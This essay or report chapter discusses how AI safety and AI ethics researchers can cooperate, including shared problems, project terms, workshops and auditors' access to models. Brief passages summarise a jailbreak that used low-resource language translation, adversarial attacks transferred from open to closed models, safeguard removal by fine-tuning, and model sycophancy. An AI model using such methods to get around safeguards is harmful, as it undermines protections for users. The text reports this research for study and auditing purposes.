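Some researchers stay apart from the other field to avoid the quarrel between the two, so that they can concentrate on technical milestones and keep their institution's funding out of political disputes. These are respectable reasons for an individual, but when most researchers stay apart, nobody corrects caricatures such as the belief that all safety researchers are committed longtermists.

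Stix and Maas argue that the main cost of division is lost influence. They wrote in 2021 that public quarrels could lead policymakers to treat researchers as competing interest groups, and that the time for shaping AI policy was limited. They support this with three historical cases:

- In nanotechnology, a public debate between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley in 2003 fixed a crude picture of the field in people's minds. Stix and Maas consider it a missed opportunity to promote responsible development.
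- In 1975, biologists and lawyers met at Asilomar in California to set shared standards for research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources.
- In the 1950s and 1960s, technical and social scientists jointly opposed missile defence systems. They agreed on concrete policy goals and built links with officials and Soviet scientists, which helped to prepare the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

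Three selected cases can't establish that unity causes success. The treaty also depended on two governments that wanted it, and Stix and Maas say only that division "may have" weakened the nanotechnologists. The missile case is still useful because those scientists had to agree on a policy but not on a general philosophy of war.

### Agreement without a shared philosophy

An incompletely theorised agreement is an agreement on what to do among people who disagree about why. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) described how judges reach them. Judges on the same court may have incompatible views of liberty or equality but still agree on who wins a case and on a narrow reason for the result. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular.

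Sunstein's *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) gives the example of endangered species. One person wants to protect them because humans have duties to nature, another because they keep ecosystems stable, and a third because an obscure plant may contain a medicine. All three can support the same law. Debating whether nature has value in itself might take years and would not change how any of them votes.

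This kind of agreement works because nobody has to concede anything fundamental. It also saves time, which matters to courts because they decide many cases, and it lets people avoid attacking each other's deepest commitments when the decision doesn't require it. Sunstein quotes Justice Stephen Breyer on why the United States Sentencing Commission relied on past practice instead of working out a rational scale of punishment. Breyer said the commission couldn't work one out because good arguments pointed in opposite directions. He suggested that anyone who doubted this should rank all crimes by how much punishment they deserve and compare the list with their friends'.

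People can also agree on a principle and disagree about its application. Almost everyone accepts that murder is wrong, but this doesn't settle the dispute over abortion. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, considers agreement on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech" crucial to making constitutions. Courts can then work out the details. A research project usually has no court, so members who agree only that AI should be "safe and fair" still have to decide among themselves what to build.

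Stix and Maas applied Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorized agreement to AI policy researchers with "near-term" and "long-term" concerns, a division that roughly matches the one between ethics and safety. They recommend such an agreement when the underlying disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. Urgency matters more for researchers than for judges, because a court must decide the case in front of it, while researchers can decline a project. Stix and Maas acknowledge that their proposal assumes AI policy is urgent, and that others may dispute this.

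They suggest four areas in which the two groups could back the same policy:

- **Publication of research.** One group worries that criminals will exploit new models or use them against vulnerable people, and the other worries about the open development of much more advanced systems. Both could support norms that make researchers consider misuse before they publish.
- **Military uses of AI.** Activists, lawyers and institutions with both kinds of concern had already worked together on regulation for years.
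- **Public discourse.** AI-generated disinformation harms people now, and it also weakens a society's ability to deal with later dangers.
- **Personal autonomy.** Limits on surveillance and manipulation would protect people today. They would also make it harder for one generation to impose its values on all later ones.

Apart from military regulation, these are proposals rather than records of success. Stix and Maas also suggest a more modest kind of project, studying which policy tools work. For example, researchers could test whether companies correct biased or unsafe products after someone names them publicly. Both sides could use the answer, whichever products they worry about most.

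Stix and Maas compare incompletely theorised agreement to the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people with different moral doctrines accept the same principles of justice. They call the two ideas broadly similar, but Sunstein insists that they are far from the same. Rawls was more interested in how people who disagree about particulars can agree on abstractions, while Sunstein was mostly interested in the reverse. In practice, researchers who look for shared principles are likely to produce another code of ethics, while those who look for a shared action may produce a test or a clause in a bill.

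### How such an agreement breaks

An agreement that doesn't state each side's reasons can fail when the facts change. Suppose an ethics researcher and a safety researcher agree that a company should delay releasing a model that writes convincing fake news. The ethics researcher wants to protect people from disinformation during an election. The safety researcher wants companies to make a habit of caution before they build something more dangerous. After the election, the ethics researcher wants the model released so that outsiders can examine it for bias, but the safety researcher's reason for delay is as strong as before. Neither has changed their mind or broken a promise, but they never had to discuss how long the delay should last.

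Stix and Maas call such agreements brittle. The partners don't know where their agreement ends, because they skipped the discussion in which they would have found out. Each partner can partly remedy this by saying at the start which changes in circumstances would end their support. They can do this without defending their whole philosophy, although they will not foresee every change.

Two groups may also agree too early, settling on one policy when a longer discussion would have led both to prefer another. Stix and Maas therefore regard these agreements as stopgaps and expect the deeper debate to continue.

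Stix and Maas's last warning is about vague agreements. A scheme that certifies AI products after specified safety tests is a policy partners can agree on, but two people can sign a statement that developers "should ensure responsible AI development" and then disagree about every product. Stix and Maas consider this the worst outcome, since the partners have stopped debating their principles without gaining a practical policy. Partners can check for vagueness by asking whether an outsider could tell if someone had violated the agreement.

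### Problems, communities and worldviews

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish three ways to bridge AI safety and AI ethics. Researchers can cooperate on a problem that matters to both fields. They can connect the two communities through institutions and personal ties, such as joint PhD programmes or shared peer review standards. Or they can try to reconcile the moral and political worldviews behind the fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue only for cooperation on problems. They leave open whether the other two are feasible or desirable, because that question would require fieldwork by sociologists and anthropologists.

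A single project needs a shared problem and enough trust among its members, perhaps six people, for them to exchange drafts and data. It doesn't require the two communities to get along or the members to share a worldview. People can test whether a hiring model discriminates, and whether a user can trick it into revealing applicants' records, without agreeing on the moral importance of people who will live in a thousand years.

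Longer collaborations require more agreement. Researchers who run a joint laboratory have to decide every year whom to hire and what to study, so they will keep facing disagreements that they could avoid in a single paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh expect cooperation on problems to help build connections between the communities over time. That is plausible, but their study of published papers did not test it.

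The choice of problem also determines which disagreements the partners can leave aside. Stix and Maas describe a dispute over whether the failures of today's systems are small versions of what might go wrong with far more capable ones. Partners can measure how often a current model fails without settling this dispute, but they have to address it if they want to predict how a future model will fail or need to decide which failures deserve most of the budget. Before they begin, partners can list the conclusions they hope to reach and mark those that depend on a disputed forecast.

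### Five openings for joint work

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for suitable problems in the 163 papers outside the disengaged group. They had a language model record which risks and remedies each paper discussed and whether the paper endorsed, qualified, contested or just described them. The model produced 94 codes for these risks and remedies and grouped them into 15 themes. In the 1,254 cases where it applied a code, it recorded an endorsement 71% of the time, a qualification 26% of the time and an objection only 1.4% of the time.

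The tiny share of objections makes the fields seem to agree more than they do. One of the codes is "Critical examination of AI concepts and narratives", so a paper could attack the idea of existential risk and still count as endorsing something. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also did not check this coding against an independent reader's judgement. Their percentages are therefore rough, and the passages they quote from the papers are often better evidence that a shared problem exists.

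#### Whether evaluations measure what they claim to

About three quarters of the papers from each field discuss what evidence a safety claim needs. In ethics, Eriksson and colleagues complain that many benchmarks lack a clear definition of what they measure. In safety, Levinstein and Herrmann examined probes, which are tools for reading information from a model's internal activity. They found that a probe meant to detect whether a sentence is true might instead detect something simpler, such as whether the sentence contains a negation. Both criticisms concern construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure.

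Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think safety evaluations are the largest opportunity for cooperation. Two thirds of the papers in compartmentalised coexistence discuss them, compared with about half of the bridging papers. Many researchers therefore already cover both fields' concerns in work on testing, but have not discussed where the fields differ. Evaluations also suit partners who distrust each other, because the partners can find that a test is invalid without agreeing on which harm is worse.

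#### Conflicts between safeguards

A safeguard against one harm can make another worse. Weidinger and colleagues note that methods for reducing toxic language have biased models' predictions against marginalised groups. Ghazi and colleagues proved that learning both robustly and privately is harder than doing either alone. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose systematic studies of how the two fields' safeguards interact and who bears the harm when they conflict.

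This opportunity needs both fields more than the others do. A safety researcher who tests only whether a filter blocks dangerous requests won't notice that it also blocks harmless questions from one group of users. If a fairness researcher removes that difference, they may not check whether the filter still works. A joint experiment would measure both effects on the same model before and after each change. The partners would then have the same results to work from, though they might still disagree about which loss to accept.

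Researchers who address the other field seldom build anything technical with it. The clearest gap is robustness against attack, which none of the 59 bridging papers addresses. None deals with noisy or unusual data either, compared with 12% of disengaged papers, but that difference could be due to chance. The same pattern appears on the ethics side. Bridging papers mention discrimination and toxicity as a risk more often than disengaged papers do (47% against 35%), yet only 18% to 25% of the papers in each of the three engaged groups contribute methods for fairness and inclusive design, compared with 30% of disengaged papers. Only two bridging papers work on methods for transparency or explanation. The fairness and transparency differences are not statistically significant individually, but they point in the same direction.

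Despite the zero for robustness, both fields have a technical interest in it. Conferences on AI ethics have published work on preventing jailbreaks, on data poisoning and on whether a model stays fair when its data change. The fields still lack a joint account of why robustness matters to each and where their solutions interfere with each other.

#### Open models

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Safety researchers study such models mostly because people may misuse them, while ethics researchers pay more attention to accountability and who controls AI. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argue that open weights protect users if a company reverses its strategy. Varshney warns that even open access may be "colonial" if people can't afford to use it.

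Of the 15 themes, only openness and security has a share of papers that differs significantly depending on how the papers engage with the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think this theme reflects a central disagreement over how much centralised control of AI is justified. They want technical research that considers misuse together with power and access. Researchers could use it to compare ways of releasing a model, but the results couldn't settle how much misuse is acceptable to prevent a few companies from controlling AI.

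#### The collective behaviour of many systems

A system that is safe on its own may cause harm in combination with others. If most large employers screen applicants with software built on the same model, an applicant whom the model misjudges will be rejected almost everywhere, and an attacker who can fool one employer's software can fool the rest. The ethics problem and the safety problem both arise because all the employers depend on one model.

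Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only six papers on this theme, which also covers collusion between AI systems and failures of coordination. This leaves a lot of room for new work, but partners would have little earlier research to build on and would probably have to create their own test environment.

#### Public oversight of competitive races

The last opening for cooperation combines two themes. Public oversight requires expertise and the power to enforce rules, and companies and states in a race have an incentive to neglect safety because any competitor that is careful alone risks falling behind. Researchers who write about these races largely agree about the problem but disagree about whether promises between developers or states can be made credible.

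Oversight appears in 13 of the 38 safety papers that bridge the two fields. Among ethics papers, it appears in one of the 21 that bridge the fields and seven of the 26 that confront AI safety. These numbers are small, so the pattern may be due to chance. If it is real, a safety researcher who wants a partner for work on auditing or incident reporting should look among ethics researchers who criticise AI safety as well as those who favour bridging.

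### Choosing between three projects

To illustrate how to choose a subject, suppose that three safety researchers and three ethics researchers have one year to produce something legislators could use, and are considering three subjects. The table lists reasons that members of each community could be expected to give, though neither community is unanimous on any of them.

| Subject | Likely reasons on the ethics side | Likely reasons on the safety side | Possible shared product | Where agreement would fail |
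|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal protection for outside testers | Auditors could look for discrimination without fear of a lawsuit | Testers could look for dangerous abilities and ways around safeguards | A draft rule that protects good-faith testing | A finding is dangerous to publish, but affected people need to know about it |
| Limits on open-weight models | For: fewer tools for abuse, such as deepfakes. Against: less outside scrutiny and more power for large companies | For: nobody can recall a model after release, and users can remove its safeguards. Against: outside safety researchers also need access | A set of tests to carry out before release | The tests find a serious danger, and withholding the model is the only effective remedy |
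| Licensing above a computing threshold | For: public control over the largest developers. Against: small systems also do harm, and licences may protect established companies | For: a regulator can measure computing power and act before training ends. Against: computing power may stop being a good sign of danger | A duty to report large training runs | The partners must decide who gets a licence and on what conditions |

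Safety and ethics researchers could both support requiring a licence for systems that use more than a set amount of computing power, since both could want more control over large companies. This threshold makes sense only if computing power is a reasonable sign of harm. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a paper that questions the assumption that more computing power means more capability and therefore more potential harm. An ethics researcher can also object that a welfare algorithm can wrongly refuse thousands of people their benefits while using very little computing power. Lowering the threshold enough to include that algorithm would also include an enormous number of harmless programs.

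Here the safety and ethics researchers can follow Sunstein's advice and choose something more specific. A duty to report large training runs to a regulator, for example, doesn't imply that only large models are dangerous, or that the regulator should refuse anyone permission. The safety researchers would get early warning, and the ethics researchers would get a public record of who is building what. The agreement would end if the safety researchers insisted on keeping the record secret.

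Limits on open-weight models are a harder case. Each side has reasons for and against them, but the strongest reasons conflict directly: the safety researcher wants to prevent an irreversible release, while the ethics researcher wants to prevent a few companies from controlling access. The six could still design tests that record both the risk of misuse and the loss of access if the company withholds the model. These tests would be useful research but a poor basis for a joint bill, because the bill would have to say what happens when a model has a high risk of misuse and withholding it would cause a large loss of access.

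Protection for outside testers is the best choice for this group. Each side wants the protection for its own work, so both would gain from it even if the safety researchers thought bias audits were unimportant and the ethics researchers considered extinction from AI a fantasy. If a company broke the rule by suing a protected tester, an outsider could also tell.

The six would still have to settle the difficult case in the last column. An auditor might discover that certain wording makes a medical chatbot give dangerous advice to patients who write in one dialect. Publishing the wording would let others reproduce the failure, but saying nothing would leave those patients at risk. The group could require the auditor to warn patients at once and withhold the exact wording until the company had fixed the fault or a set period had passed. If the group can't agree on a rule for such a case in its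 first few meetings, it should limit the draft to protecting the testing and leave out publication.

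## Agreeing on evidence, money, credit and public statements

The six researchers who want to protect outside testers now have to show a legislator that legal threats prevent useful testing. One wants to survey two hundred testers. Another prefers long interviews with eight testers who have received a lawyer's letter, and a third would compare how many faults outsiders report to companies when they have legal protection and when they don't. All six could support the rule and still disagree about which evidence would prove it is needed. They may also disagree about whose money to accept, whose name goes first and what each of them can tell a journalist. These questions are easier to settle before work starts, because nobody yet knows whose results or reputation each answer will favour.

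### What counts as evidence

For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people and interviewed 17, drawing on both fields, about research with human participants, including interviews, surveys and controlled experiments. They recruited largely through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). They grouped survey respondents by discipline rather than by whether they belonged to the safety or ethics community: 32 technical researchers, 26 sociotechnical researchers (who study AI together with the people and institutions around it), 25 in governance and 10 in normative fields such as philosophy. The technical group only roughly matches AI safety, since it could include a fairness researcher who mostly builds models.

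Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines least. They also showed a weaker preference for studies with human participants. For four risks, respondents rated the usefulness of such studies and of methods without participants, such as an automated benchmark. Sociotechnical researchers rated human studies 0.74 points higher than the alternatives. This preference was smaller by 0.32 points among technical researchers, 0.33 for future harms and 0.38 for low-risk ones. If the 0.74 refers to a high-risk, current harm, as it would in the usual setup for such a model, the estimates combine as follows.

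| Type of risk | Sociotechnical preference for human studies | Technical preference for human studies |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, current (biased decisions) | +0.74 | +0.42 |
| High risk, future (human extinction) | +0.41 | +0.09 |
| Low risk, current (loss of skills) | +0.36 | +0.04 |
| Low risk, future | +0.03 | −0.29 |

Technical researchers therefore also prefer human studies when a serious harm is already happening, but they have almost no preference when the risk is extinction. Partners on a project about distant catastrophe will probably argue more about method than the six will about legal threats. The real gap may be larger than the table shows, because Bo and colleagues think they reached too few of the people who most dislike human studies.

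In the interviews, one technical researcher suspected that qualitative evidence is easier to manipulate than numbers. A sociotechnical researcher answered the common complaint about small samples by saying that ten people can teach you a lot if you ask the right questions. Some interviewees also distrusted quantitative evidence, including a technical researcher who called benchmarks that score a model from 0 to 100 "totally arbitrary" and a governance researcher who considered existing randomised trials of people using AI badly designed. Another technical researcher complained that red-teaming reports often describe successful attacks in too little detail for anyone to reproduce them.

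Two projects presented at a Stanford workshop in November 2023 show what each kind of evidence can add (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*). Both teams wanted to know what rules the public would give a language model. Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind presented a study using in-person focus groups with people from four marginalised groups in the United States, such as women and African Americans. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic presented a project in which a representative sample of 1,000 Americans proposed rules and voted on them. In both cases the rules differed from those developers had written.

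The focus groups let participants explain and debate their reasons. The vote produced a set of rules that Ganguli's team could compare with Anthropic's own by training one model on each. The model trained on the public's rules performed as well as the other and showed slightly less bias. The audience objected that researchers, not participants, had turned the focus group discussions into rules, and that a vote that keeps only widely supported rules may favour the majority.

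The six could require every member to accept every piece of evidence. This would make their case hard to attack but let the member with the strictest standards choose the method. They could instead let people who know each method judge the evidence it produces. This is quicker and fairer to unfamiliar work, but no member would have to believe the half of the paper they didn't judge. Or they could use each method to answer a different question. Interviews would show how a legal threat changes what a tester does, and a survey would show how many testers have received one. Separate questions suit this group best because a legislator is likely to ask both. The six should also write down in advance which results would make them change the draft.

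One sign of trouble is that someone who approved the interviews calls them anecdotes after reading them. Another is that the paper includes a few interview quotations for decoration but bases its conclusions on other evidence. Bo and colleagues call this "human-washing", the superficial inclusion of human subjects to make a study look valid.

### Who pays and who may refuse a funder

Bo and colleagues asked respondents to rate, from 0 to 4, how much certain barriers had affected their research with human participants. Lack of time scored highest, at 2.6, followed by lack of funding at 2.3, lack of participants at 1.8 and lack of collaborators at 1.7. A joint project that includes interviews will face these barriers too, although they are not specific to work between the two communities.

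One interviewee had to abandon a $300,000 neuroscience study of people working with AI after losing a grant. Another put the cost of computational work at less than $1,000 per paper. These are two people's estimates for very different projects. A short survey costs far less than a neuroscience study, and training a large model costs far more than $1,000. Two other interviewees said their laboratories supported their human research adequately.

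Even a much smaller difference would matter to the six. If they split their budget equally between the communities, the members who interview testers could run out of money while those who analyse existing reports still had some left. They should therefore divide the budget according to what each task costs, and protect the money for interviews so that they don't cancel any to cover their first overspend. They also need a university to review the ethics of the interviews, since non-profits and companies often have no formal process for this. One interviewee, a manager at a non-profit, pays for student fellowships at universities partly for this reason.

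The safety side is more likely to bring the money. A governance researcher told Bo and colleagues that at IASEAI "the safety groups have money and presence". In the podcast episode *The Future of Life Open Letter*, Eleanor Drage, an AI ethics researcher at Cambridge, said that work on equality and AI receives much less funding than work on existential risk, and her Cambridge colleague Kerry McInerney agreed that one community has too much. None of them gave figures. Bo and colleagues add that the wording of funding calls discourages some applicants, and cite OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project as programmes aimed mainly at technical work. An interviewee who reviews grant applications had seen funders begin to include sociotechnical research.

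The quickest option is to ask a funder that one side already knows. This will often be a safety funder, and the ethics members may then have to defend taking its money to colleagues who distrust it. If each side pays for its own part, both stay independent, but the richer side can do more and will probably influence the result more. A foundation with no strong tie to either community avoids both problems but may take longer to find. For work with companies, Bo and colleagues suggest that a non-profit could act as an intermediary, so that researchers can use a company's resources without letting it direct the research.

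Partners also need a rule for refusing money. If every member has a veto, nobody has to work with money they object to, but one person can leave the whole project without funds. Letting members decline payment while staying on the paper is less disruptive, though readers may not notice that a particular author took no money. The six could agree on a list of acceptable funders before anyone applies, and give each member two weeks to object to any addition. Warning signs include a member first hearing of an application after a colleague has sent it, or a funder asking to approve drafts.

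### Authorship and vetoes

Bo and colleagues did not ask about authorship terms, so the case for any particular rule rests on argument rather than their findings. Names matter more in a cross-community project than in most research, because readers will treat an author's name as an endorsement by that author's community. The fields also have different publishing habits. One interviewee found it hard to establish credibility across theoretical AI research and the study of how people use computers, partly because their publication norms are incompatible.

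Partners can list authors alphabetically, which avoids a contest but hides who did the work. Ordering them by contribution rewards effort, but partners may undervalue work they don't understand, such as months spent gaining interviewees' trust. They can also write two papers from the same data, each led by an author from one side and aimed at that side's journals or conferences. This helps junior researchers, who need first authorship in their own field, but it takes longer. With any of these arrangements, a short statement of who did what lets an author take credit for the interviews without appearing to have made the forecasts. An early sign of trouble is that one side writes the introduction and conclusion while the other fills in a section in the middle.

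A rule for vetoes has to protect authors from signing claims they reject, and also protect unwelcome results from the authors.

| Rule | For | Against | Early sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every author must approve the whole text | Nobody signs a claim they reject | One person can delay or weaken everything | Members trade deletions |
| A majority decides | The work keeps moving | Six people can split three against three, and the losers' names still lend support | Votes follow community lines |
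| Authors may remove their names but not the text | The findings survive a disagreement | A missing name may look like a public quarrel | Someone threatens to withdraw over small points |
| Authors may veto conclusions but not results | Nobody can suppress an unwelcome number | Partners must agree where results end and conclusions begin | Someone disputes a method only after seeing what it found |

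The last rule is the best one for the six if they combine it with the right to remove one's name. They could then publish a finding that legal threats rarely stop anyone from testing, even though it would weaken the case for their own bill.

### Speaking in public while working together

McInerney is also in one of the better-known partnerships between the communities. She and Haydn Belfield co-chair the Global Politics of AI project at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, according to the centre. Belfield had spent six years at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to the University of Cambridge's staff profile *Haydn Belfield*, and most of his work concerns AI and security. McInerney studies race, gender, political violence and AI, and is a fellow of the AI Now Institute, according to the University of Glasgow's *Kerry McInerney* (2024). Their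 project belongs to two programmes, one on AI's future risks and one on narratives and justice, and is also part of a larger programme that Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, funds.

One of the project's aims is to defuse harmful language about international competition in AI, which both sides have reasons to oppose. On the podcast, McInerney objected that talk of a race spreads fear, portrays AI as a weapon and encourages companies to see ethics as a delay. She drew on work by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs one of the project's two hosts, the programme on future risks. A safety researcher can oppose the same language because developers in a race may skip precautions.

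In the same episode, McInerney criticised the safety side, complaining that the 2023 pause letter made large language models seem inevitable when companies should have asked whether to build them at all. But she also disliked the division into ethics people and safety people, and said the two have common ground and "often will get on very well". Like Deborah Raji, she has criticised the other side in public and still worked with one of its members. Her case doesn't show which terms made that possible, because LCFI describes the project's questions and structure but not how the chairs settle disputes. Co-chairing a project is also weaker evidence of cooperation than co-signing a paper.

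Writing from the safety side on the Effective Altruism Forum, as Sean_o_h, Ó hÉigeartaigh said that some ethics researchers are hostile, but not all. He has the same conversation in reverse with his ethics colleagues, telling them that a few of the most committed safety people will never see work on bias as anything but a trivial waste of time. He thinks nobody has to convince everyone as long as there is a core of cooperative work, and he gave Belfield and McInerney's project as an example. This is an anecdote from someone whose own programme hosts the project, but it supports the sensible recruiting rule of judging prospective partners by their own conduct rather than by the loudest members of their community.

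The most workable rule for the six is probably that members may say what they like about either field, must warn their partners before they criticise the joint work, and may not claim to speak for the group. McInerney could have recorded her podcast under this rule without asking anyone. The rule is failing if members learn of each other's objections from social media, or if one member keeps apologising in private for what another has posted. The six could instead promise not to criticise each other's fields until the project ends. That would avoid conflict, but colleagues might think an ethics researcher who suddenly went quiet had been co-opted. They could also appoint one spokesperson, which prevents contradictory statements but gives that person a great deal of influence.

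### The risk to junior researchers

In the survey by Bo and colleagues, effects on a researcher's career were a minor barrier on average, at 0.93 out of 4, but some individual cases were serious. A woman in theoretical AI avoided human studies for fear that colleagues would think she was there only because of her sex and was doing "woman" research. One doctoral student's adviser wanted to improve benchmark scores and build artificial general intelligence, so the student planned to work sociotechnical interests into a thesis that still looked like ordinary AI research. Another student's mentors opposed work with human participants altogether.

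These researchers were penalised, or feared they would be, for their choice of method rather than for working with the other community. A student who interviews people for a joint project might be penalised for both the method and the collaboration, but the survey can't show how common that is. Senior researchers who recommend cooperation also risk less than their students do. Ó hÉigeartaigh, for example, directs a programme, and a hostile post is unlikely to keep him from getting his next job.

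Bo and colleagues recommend co-supervision, so that a student doesn't depend on one adviser's agenda. The partners can also promise each junior member a result to publish alone in their own field, and let them co-author the paper without signing any public statement that accompanies it. If a junior researcher asks to leave the project off a CV or out of a conference talk, the others should find out why.

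### Leaving the project

A member may want to leave because their reason for supporting the bill no longer applies, or because a colleague has taken a job at a company that the bill would regulate. Letting people leave at any time is fairest to the person leaving, but it can ruin a study halfway through. Letting them leave only at fixed stages, such as after the interviews or the first draft, gives the others time to adjust. The six could combine the two rules by letting anyone stop work at once but asking them to help with the handover for a month.

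Collaborators also have to decide what happens when a member leaves. Published papers keep all their authors, but anyone who asks should have their name removed from unpublished drafts. Interview recordings are more difficult, because a tester who spoke in confidence to a university researcher may not want that researcher to take a copy to a job at an AI company. The consent form should therefore specify who may keep the recordings and what happens to them if that person changes employer. A member who leaves should be free to say so publicly and explain why, but not to quote other people's drafts.

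People usually stop commenting on drafts before they announce that they are leaving a project. The group can agree that if a member misses two deadlines, someone will ask them directly whether they want to continue. More than one person should also know the contacts in each community, since few researchers could replace a member who connects the two.

### Results from workshops and conferences

Most researchers have no such group and may look for partners at events. A workshop can succeed without any of these terms because people can present finished work and go home, so attendance is weak evidence of cooperation.

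The SoLaR workshop series began at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2023) lists twelve organisers, including the safety researchers David Krueger and Samuel Bowman, as well as Su Lin Blodgett, who studies bias in language technology. NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2024) gives collaboration between the AI safety and FATE communities as an example of what the organisers of the second workshop wanted to promote. Six of the original twelve organisers returned that year, joined by Yejin Choi, who had spoken at the first workshop. Organising a workshop is a modest form of joint work, because the organisers have to agree on a programme.

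Some of the papers also concerned both communities. For the best paper of 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, and GPT-4 gave usable answers 79% of the time. Unequal treatment of languages had mostly hurt their speakers, but here it let anyone with a translation tool get around the safeguards. Swanand Kadhe and colleagues found that a method for removing training data from a model can make the model less fair. Both teams had written their papers before the workshops. The programmes list speakers and papers but not collaborations, so they don't show whether any began there.

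By 2025 the workshop had moved to COLM, a conference on language models. COLM's *Third Workshop on Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR) 2025* (2025) describes two tracks with separate reviewers. One was for mathematical and computational papers, on bias as well as alignment, and the other was for research with human participants, philosophy and policy. The organisers thus divided papers by method rather than by subject. This gave authors reviewers who understood their work, but the two groups of reviewers did not have to agree on what counts as evidence.

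The Stanford workshop brought AI safety and FATE researchers together for two days. Its best example of common ground was an argument by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, based on a proof he had published with Simon Zhuang. If a person cares about several independent things but a system can measure and pursue only some of them, the system can improve its score by taking resources from the rest. Under mild assumptions, the outcome eventually becomes arbitrarily bad for that person. Hadfield-Menell extended the argument from one person who cares about several things to several people. Someone whose concerns the system ignores ends up worse off than before, rather than just missing out on the benefits. This makes a standard safety argument a reason to include marginalised groups. Audience members pointed out that the conclusion may not hold if the things people care about are connected, as they often are.

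The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety* reports that Seth Lazar, a co-organiser, and other participants were already planning related events. Meetings are not joint work in themselves, but one project presented at Stanford shows how they can lead to it. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face described a framework for evaluating the social impact of generative AI, with seven categories from bias to environmental costs. A series of workshops with 30 experts from industry, universities, civil society and government informed the framework. The experts did not necessarily come from both the safety and ethics communities, but their meetings contributed to a document that other people could use.

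The IASEAI conference attracts both communities, but one sociotechnical researcher told Bo and colleagues that its attempts to bridge them were superficial and "didn't quite work this year". Still, Bo and colleagues found most of their participants through the conference. Three of the six authors also work with technical AI safety, so their paper may be a small case of cooperation. Another author, Shalaleh Rismani, had spoken at the Stanford workshop in 2023, though there is no evidence that she met her co-authors there. Organisers who want better evidence could ask participants a year later whom they have worked with and what they have produced.

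## Securing outside auditors' access to AI systems

The six researchers want a law to protect outside testers, but testers also need access to the systems they examine. An AI audit is a structured evaluation of how well a system, or the company behind it, meets stated requirements. Ethics researchers want independent audits mainly to find discrimination and hold someone accountable for it, while safety researchers want them mainly to find dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) lists both discrimination and deception among the things an audit can assess, and adds that AI companies are reluctant to give auditors access to their models.

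### What each level of access can reveal

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the levels of access in the table below. The questions are examples of what an auditor from each community might ask.

| Access | What the auditor gets | A question about unfairness | A question about danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's answers to inputs the auditor chooses | Does the system reject women more often than equally qualified men? | Does it explain how to make a weapon if the user words the request oddly? |
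| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | How close did the answer come to changing when only the applicant's name changed? | When the model refused, how probable was the harmful answer? |
| White-box | The whole model, including its internal activity and the ability to retrain it | Does the model infer an applicant's race when the form omits it? | Does a little retraining bring back an ability that the developer tried to remove? |
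| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, internal test results and help from staff | Who rated the training examples, and whom did the data leave out? | What did the developer's own tests find, and how did it respond? |

Black-box access is enough to show that a problem exists. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends it as the minimum that any informative audit needs. An auditor can easily query an AI system thousands of times and see how it would behave in practice, and the same method works on any model. Black-box access also carries fewer risks than deeper access. This position is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view, since black-box access can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient.

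No finite number of queries can prove that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor sends 3,000 typical requests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But a rate of 0.05% would still mean 50,000 failures a week in a system with 100 million weekly users, even if each user sent only one request. The calculation also assumes that the auditor's requests resemble those of real users, and attackers deliberately send unusual ones.

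Black-box results can also mislead. A system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have biases in its underlying reasoning. A developer who knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the flaw.

White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient because an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would push the output towards a failure, instead of guessing. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using this method on an open model, then found that the attacks also worked on the closed ones. The ability to retrain a model also matters, because researchers have almost entirely undone language models' safeguards by retraining them on a small number of harmful examples.

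Casper and colleagues illustrate the value of internal access with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. With queries alone, an auditor can only collect conversations in which the model did not pander to a conservative or a liberal user. With internal access, the auditor can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This is stronger evidence than the conversations, but it isn't proof, because the classifier may have been too weak to detect the information.

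Auditors cannot learn from queries or internal access why the developer built the system as it did. Abeba Birhane and colleagues found hateful and sexual material in widely used training datasets by examining the data. If a developer hired an unrepresentative group to rate a model's answers, an auditor can use documents that describe the group to work out which social biases to look for. The developer's staff can save the auditor weeks of work by supplying code and settings that they have already tested.

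Access is also of little use to an auditor who can't afford to run the tests. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* points out that more data or computing power may make an audit possible even when a company refuses to open its model. These resources could matter most to ethics researchers, who tend to have less money but can answer many of their questions by comparing large numbers of decisions.

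### A safe harbour for testers

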